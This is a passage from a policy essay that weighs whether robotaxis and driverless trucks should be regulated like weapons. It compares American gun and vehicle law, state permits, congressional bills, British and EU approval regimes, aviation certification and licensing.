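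Mexico relied on the same exception and lost. In 2021 it sued several American gun makers, alleging that they had aided illegal sales to traffickers who armed the drug cartels. In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously ordered an end to the case. Justice Kagan wrote that Mexico had plausibly alleged that the makers knew some dealers sold to traffickers, and perhaps that they were indifferent to it. But to have aided the crime, the makers had to have taken part in the sales and wanted them to happen.

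The 2005 Act would make little difference to a cyclist hit by a robotaxi that ran a red light, because no criminal is involved and the exception for defects would apply. It would matter a great deal if a hacker had taken over the car. The exception does not apply when a criminal deliberately fired the gun, because the law treats the shooting as the sole cause of the injury. A similar rule for cars would probably defeat the claim that the company should have secured its software. Ordinary tort law at least lets a court consider whether the company was careless in failing to guard against hijacking. Weapons-style liability would therefore protect the company in the case where the comparison with weapons is strongest.

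### Stricter gun laws and arms exports

Supporters of the argument could fairly say that they had a stricter model in mind than American gun law. In Britain, a person who wants a rifle needs a certificate from the police, who must be satisfied that the applicant has a good reason for having it and can be trusted with it. Officers normally visit the applicant's home to check how the rifle will be kept. Parliament banned nearly all private handguns in 1997, after a gunman killed 16 children and their teacher at a school in Dunblane.

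A certificate of this kind would let police refuse a robotaxi company with a careless record or unsecured depots. Britain also tests the guns themselves. Before a dealer can sell a gun, an official proof house must fire an overloaded charge through it to check that the barrel holds. This resembles checking the strength of a car's brakes, and a test like this could not show whether a car will recognize a pedestrian at dusk.

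The International Traffic in Arms Regulations require American companies to get the State Department's permission before sending listed weapons abroad or sharing the technical data behind them with foreigners, even inside the United States. If the list covered robotaxis, Waymo would need permission to send cars to Tokyo, where it has been testing, and to let many of its foreign engineers see the code. That might make it harder for a hostile government to find a weakness in the software, but it would also make it harder for a foreign safety regulator to examine the system. The American ban on Chinese and Russian driving software already works a little like export control in reverse, and it did not require classifying cars as arms.

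### American vehicle rules in late 2026

Vehicle law regulates the machine first. Since 1966 the federal government has set safety standards for new vehicles, including for brakes, lights and crash protection. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles comply and do not need federal approval before sale. NHTSA can later test the vehicles, investigate defects and order recalls.

None of these standards measures how well software drives. The brake standard requires a car to stop within a set distance once someone applies the brakes. In June NHTSA proposed letting cars that no human can drive omit the brake pedal, provided they still stop in the same distance. NHTSA said that whether software brakes at the right moment is a separate question, according to *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), a review by the law firm Covington.

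A company can put driving software into an ordinary car with a steering wheel and pedals, as Waymo has done, without federal approval. If it removes the pedals, it needs an exemption, and to get one it generally has to show that the vehicle is as safe as one that complies with federal safety standards. Oddly, then, the rules require a federal review for removing the brake pedal but not for removing the driver. This gives supporters of the weapons argument something to object to, since premise 3 is about the missing driver.

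In July NHTSA granted the first such exemption for a commercial robotaxi. Zoox, which Amazon owns, may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, under conditions that NHTSA can adapt as the technology changes, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. Techdirt, a blog sharply critical of both Tesla and the government, reported that Tesla put Cybercabs on the road in Austin without going through that process, and that by September NHTSA was investigating whether they meet the standards. In October NHTSA proposed further equipment rules for vehicles driven only by software, including rules on cyan lights. Carter (2026), in *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*, thinks the changes suit Tesla in particular.

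NHTSA has more power after vehicles are deployed. A standing order from 2021, which the Trump administration loosened in 2025, requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving. In May those reports helped prompt NHTSA to investigate Avride, whose robotaxis had crashed in Texas while changing lanes or responding to other vehicles, according to Covington. On July 8 NHTSA wrote to developers about driverless cars that had blocked ambulances or driven into emergency scenes. It called a car that cannot deal safely with emergency crews "a danger to the general public" (Fischer 2026, *Green Lights and Red Flags*), but the letter set no standard that a company could pass or fail.

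NHTSA is now working on a safety standard for self-driving vehicles. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, wants tests of "behavioral competencies", written so that a manufacturer can "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements", according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Morrison hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. The work is at an early stage, since the agency must first ask the public how to assess the systems. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* promised the same standards in September, but the strategy is not binding. The strategy also commits the department to promoting American self-certification abroad, according to Fischer's *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (2026).

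In June, NHTSA withdrew the Biden administration's proposal for a voluntary program of closer federal review. Companies had suggested that few of them would join, and safety groups had complained that a voluntary program was too weak. Both objections seem right, and together they make a fair case for a mandatory program.

### State permits and California's trucks

States control licensing, registration and traffic law, so a driverless car may face a strict permit system in one state and very little regulation in another. California has one of the strictest systems. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and deployment, and the state's utilities regulator decides whether a robotaxi company may carry paying passengers. The permits proved useful when the state suspended Cruise's after the dragging in San Francisco.

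On April 28 this year, California's motor vehicle department approved rules that lifted the state's ban on driverless vehicles of more than 10,000 pounds on public roads. The first permits, for Aurora and Kodiak, require a safety driver in the seat and keep the trucks off roads with limits of 25 mph or less unless they are on a direct route (铅笔如有神助, *自动驾驶卡车获准在加州高速公路测试 两大公司率先获批*, 2026). By late September, Kodiak was hauling produce between Fresno and Los Angeles with a driver behind the wheel (Heavy Duty Trucking, *Kodiak Hauls Produce in California Autonomous Truck Pilot*, 2026).

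The Teamsters are suing in a state court in Alameda County to repeal the rules. The union says the department skipped a required study of the economic effects and gave too little weight to the danger to other road users. Chenoweth (2026) reports in *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* that other states are also writing rules for driverless trucks despite public wariness.

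### Bills in Congress

Congress has not passed a general law on automated vehicles. The automated truck bill that has advanced furthest is the BUILD America 250 Act, a transport funding bill that the House transportation committee approved by 62 votes to 2 in May. Peters, Fischer and Little (2026) describe its main provisions in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, though despite the title, only the committee has voted. The Department of Transportation would have two years to write a standard requiring makers of driverless trucks to show, in a documented safety case, that their trucks are at least as safe as those with human drivers. Automated school buses, and automated trucks carrying hazardous materials that require warning placards, would still need a person on board. Remote drivers would need commercial licenses and would have to work in the United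 States.

The federal bill addresses the worry about heavy trucks more carefully than Pete Harckham's New York bill, because it would require a human on board only for the loads and passengers that would make a crash worst, and would base the rules for other trucks on evidence about safety. It would also confirm that federal power to override state truck-safety rules extends to automated trucks, so a New York law might be overridden.

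Davis (2026), who writes for an advocacy group that opposes the bill, reports in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* that the full House never voted on it. Congress has instead extended the current transport law to December 11 (APTA, *Congress Passes CR and Surface Transportation Authorization Extension*, 2026). Unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January, though Davis reports that the Democrat likely to lead the committee wants to start from the bill's text.

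The SELF DRIVE Act would cover automated cars more broadly, setting safety standards, overriding state laws on automated vehicles and letting makers leave out steering wheels, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). It passed a House subcommittee in February by 12 votes to 11. Every Democrat opposed it, objecting that it would take safety powers from the states too early, as Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills* reports. The bill also relies on safety cases, but Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety complained that companies would not routinely have to send them to the government, according to Smart Cities Dive. His objection is strong, because a safety case that no regulator reads until after a crash does little more than supply evidence for the lawsuit.

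A narrower bill from Representative Kevin Mullin would require operators to have a hotline that answers first responders within 30 seconds and to clear their cars from an emergency area within two minutes of an official notice.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles designed to ensure that authorized vehicles drive at least as safely as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is higher than that of the average driver, and British courts use the same idea to judge careless driving.

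Before a vehicle can drive itself on British roads, the government has to authorize it, and a company has to take legal responsibility for how it drives. Where nobody in the vehicle is ready to take over, the operator needs a license as well. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for how it drives. A company that hides safety information from the regulator commits a crime, and so may its senior managers. Inspectors can investigate incidents without having to assign blame, much as the NTSB does in the United States.

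Most of this is not yet in operation. In 2025 the government said it aimed to put the full Act into effect in the second half of 2027, with permits for paid pilot services before that. The principles will also have to turn "careful and competent" into a standard engineers can test, because the phrase does not set how many miles or what simulated crashes would be enough.

### Approval in the European Union and the United Nations

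Since 2022 the European Union has had a specific type-approval regulation for fully automated driving systems. The manufacturer must explain its safety concept and how it manages safety, and the approval authority checks the documents and tests the vehicle on a track and on roads. After approval the manufacturer must keep reporting on how the system performs. The regulation initially covered only small series of up to 1,500 vehicles of a type per year. In Germany, a state authority must also approve the area in which a driverless vehicle will operate.

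The regulation offers a possible target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 30 mph, that is about 0.33 deaths per 100 million miles, a little over a quarter of the American rate for 2024. Showing through driving alone, with 95% confidence, that vehicles meet the target would take 30 million hours, or 900 million miles, without a death. Waymo's 271.3 million miles are less than a third of that, so an authority has to rely heavily on simulation, track tests and its assessment of the company's methods.

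The EU's AI Act classes AI that serves as a safety component of a vehicle as high-risk when the vehicle needs outside approval. Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply to such vehicles directly. Instead, the Commission has to take them into account when it writes vehicle rules, so the type-approval authority stays in charge. The Act excludes systems supplied exclusively for military purposes, so moving robotaxis into that category would remove them from the Act entirely.

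In June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle rules approved a global technical regulation on automated driving, along with changes to about 90 other regulations so they can apply to driverless vehicles. The United States, China, the EU, Japan, Canada and Britain supported it, according to Covington. It has no force in the United States until NHTSA turns it into a rule, and NHTSA has not said how or when it will.

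### Gun law and vehicle law compared

| | US federal gun law | US vehicle law | British and EU vehicle approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rules control | Who makes, sells and possesses guns | The vehicle, and in some states the operator | The vehicle, its software and the company behind it |
| When the state acts | Before a business opens and before a dealer's sale | Mostly after sale, but before use in states with permits | Before use, with monitoring afterwards |
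| Safety test | None for most domestic guns | Brakes, lights and crash protection, but not yet the software's driving | The driving system as a whole |
| Data duties | Dealers keep sales records and report thefts | Companies report crashes and safety defects | Companies report on safety in service |
| Liability | The 2005 Act blocks most suits over criminal misuse | No general shield for makers | Insurers often pay first and can then pursue the maker |

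The records differ because they serve different purposes. A dealer's sales record helps police trace a gun after a crime, while a crash report can reveal a fault that thousands of other cars share.

The entry on liability for American vehicles could change. Federal law says that meeting a safety standard does not by itself excuse a maker from common-law liability, but in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) the Supreme Court held that a federal safety standard blocked a claim that Honda should have installed an airbag. If NHTSA writes a standard for automated driving, makers may argue that meeting it protects them from suits over how their software drives. Whoever drafts the standard should settle that point openly, because a weak standard that also blocked suits would leave victims worse off than no standard.

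### Aviation certification

Driverless fleets are more like airliners than guns, since fleets and airliners both carry the public, kill by accident and depend on complicated software. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the design, the factory, each aircraft and the airline, and it licenses the pilots and mechanics. Its rules require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, and the guidance puts the acceptable chance of any one catastrophic failure condition at about one in a billion flight hours. That figure is not directly comparable with the EU's suggested target for automated vehicles, which covers all deaths rather than one kind of failure.

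A rule against single points of failure would have prohibited some of the worst decisions in self-driving car development. For example, an aviation-style reviewer would almost certainly have objected to Uber's test car in Tempe because its only remaining safeguard was the backup driver.

But the quality of certification depends on who does it. Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA had left much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees, and Congress tightened the system in 2020. A vehicle regulator with few software engineers would be tempted to delegate in the same way.

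The other problem is speed, since certifying a new airliner takes years and robotaxi software changes far more often than an airliner's controls do. In November 2025, Waymo corrected the school-bus fault across its whole fleet within two weeks. If every update had needed months of review, the cars might have kept passing school buses, although a review might also have caught the fault before the August release. A sensible version for cars would require approval for releases that change how the vehicle drives, but let a company send out an urgent correction or stop the fleet at once, with the review afterwards.

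### Driver licensing for software

If premise 3 is right that the licensed driver restrains the vehicle, an obvious answer is to license the software, but a short road test would show less about software than about a human learner. Examiners know a lot about people in general, so they can expect that someone who parks and turns left safely will also recognize a child in a Halloween costume. Software may pass the same test without that ability.

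A road test is also too short to show how often software will crash. By Waymo's figures, human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. Software a hundred times as dangerous would still have a 99.6% chance of finishing a ten-mile test without one. An examiner would notice clumsy driving but not a rare, fatal error. In 2012 Nevada gave one of Google's cars a road test. Google chose the route and its engineers had to take over twice, but the state still issued a license for testing.

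Other parts of licensing apply much better to self-driving vehicles. New drivers in many places may not drive late at night or carry several friends until they have some experience, and California's series of permits uses the same idea for companies. Suspension is more powerful for software than for people, because one order can stop a whole fleet. To be fair to companies, a regulator would also need narrower penalties, such as a ban on driving at night or in one district, because one car's bad turn should not shut down a city's robotaxi service.

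### Weight and speed limits

American law already sorts some vehicles by weight and speed. Small vehicles that cannot exceed 25 mph have to meet a much less demanding federal standard than ordinary cars. Robomart, which makes a driverless delivery vehicle, has asked NHTSA for an exemption from part of that standard. Interstate highways generally have a weight limit of 80,000 pounds, and drivers of the heaviest trucks need a commercial license.

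Lowering a truck's speed from 65 to 55 mph removes 28% of its kinetic energy. A regulator could impose that cap on driverless trucks while they build up a record, and it would be easy to enforce because software, unlike a human driver, would not speed out of impatience. But the cap would do as much good on trucks with human drivers, and a truck moving much slower than the surrounding traffic is also a hazard. American policy is moving away from tighter limits on both speed and weight. The government dropped a proposal for speed limiters on heavy trucks in 2025, and *The Build America 250 Act* (Betham, 2026) describes growing support for higher weight limits. A truck 10% heavier than today's would have to slow from 65 to 62 mph to carry the same kinetic energy.

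### What would satisfy the weak reading

Whether current rules satisfy the weak reading of the argument depends on which weapons are used for comparison. California's permits for self-driving vehicles are stricter than the federal rules on buying a rifle, so they already meet the demand of someone who means ordinary American guns, though that person probably wants more. The Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons, which require testing and senior approval, are a better benchmark. Federal vehicle law has no equivalent, because it doesn't require anyone in government to examine a robotaxi's software before the vehicle drives among the public.

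Weight and speed limits would not be enough on their own, since they don't affect how often the software fails. A road test for software would be too easy to pass. Britain's Act would meet the weak reading once in force, because it combines approval before use with a safety standard, a responsible company and criminal penalties for concealment. EU type approval nearly meets it. Aviation-style certification would go further than most weapons law. In the United States, the truck provisions of the BUILD America 250 Act would nearly meet the weak reading if officials reviewed each safety case before the trucks ran, but not if companies only kept the safety cases on file.

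Defenders of the present American rules have a serious case. Waymo expanded under self-certification and state permits, and if its own comparison is right, its cars have about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. At this year's pace of roughly 180 million miles, a system that delayed the company by one year would have led to about 560 more injury crashes. A written test can also become outdated, or companies may design their cars just to pass it. The rules that apply after sale do have force, as the recalls of Waymo's cars show.

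The calculation depends on the company being Waymo, though. Nobody could have known in advance that its cars would do so well, and in states that require little, the same rules let a less safe rival onto the road. Safety groups therefore want more testing and stricter evaluation before deployment, while the industry stresses the lives that automation could save soon, according to a Congressional Research Service report on automated vehicles (2026). Regulators could address both concerns by requiring more proof of safety as the possible harm grows. A company running 20 small cars at 25 mph might only need to get a permit and report crashes. One that wants to run 5,000 taxis, or a few hundred 40-ton trucks at highway speed, should first have to convince an outside reviewer that its vehicles are safe.
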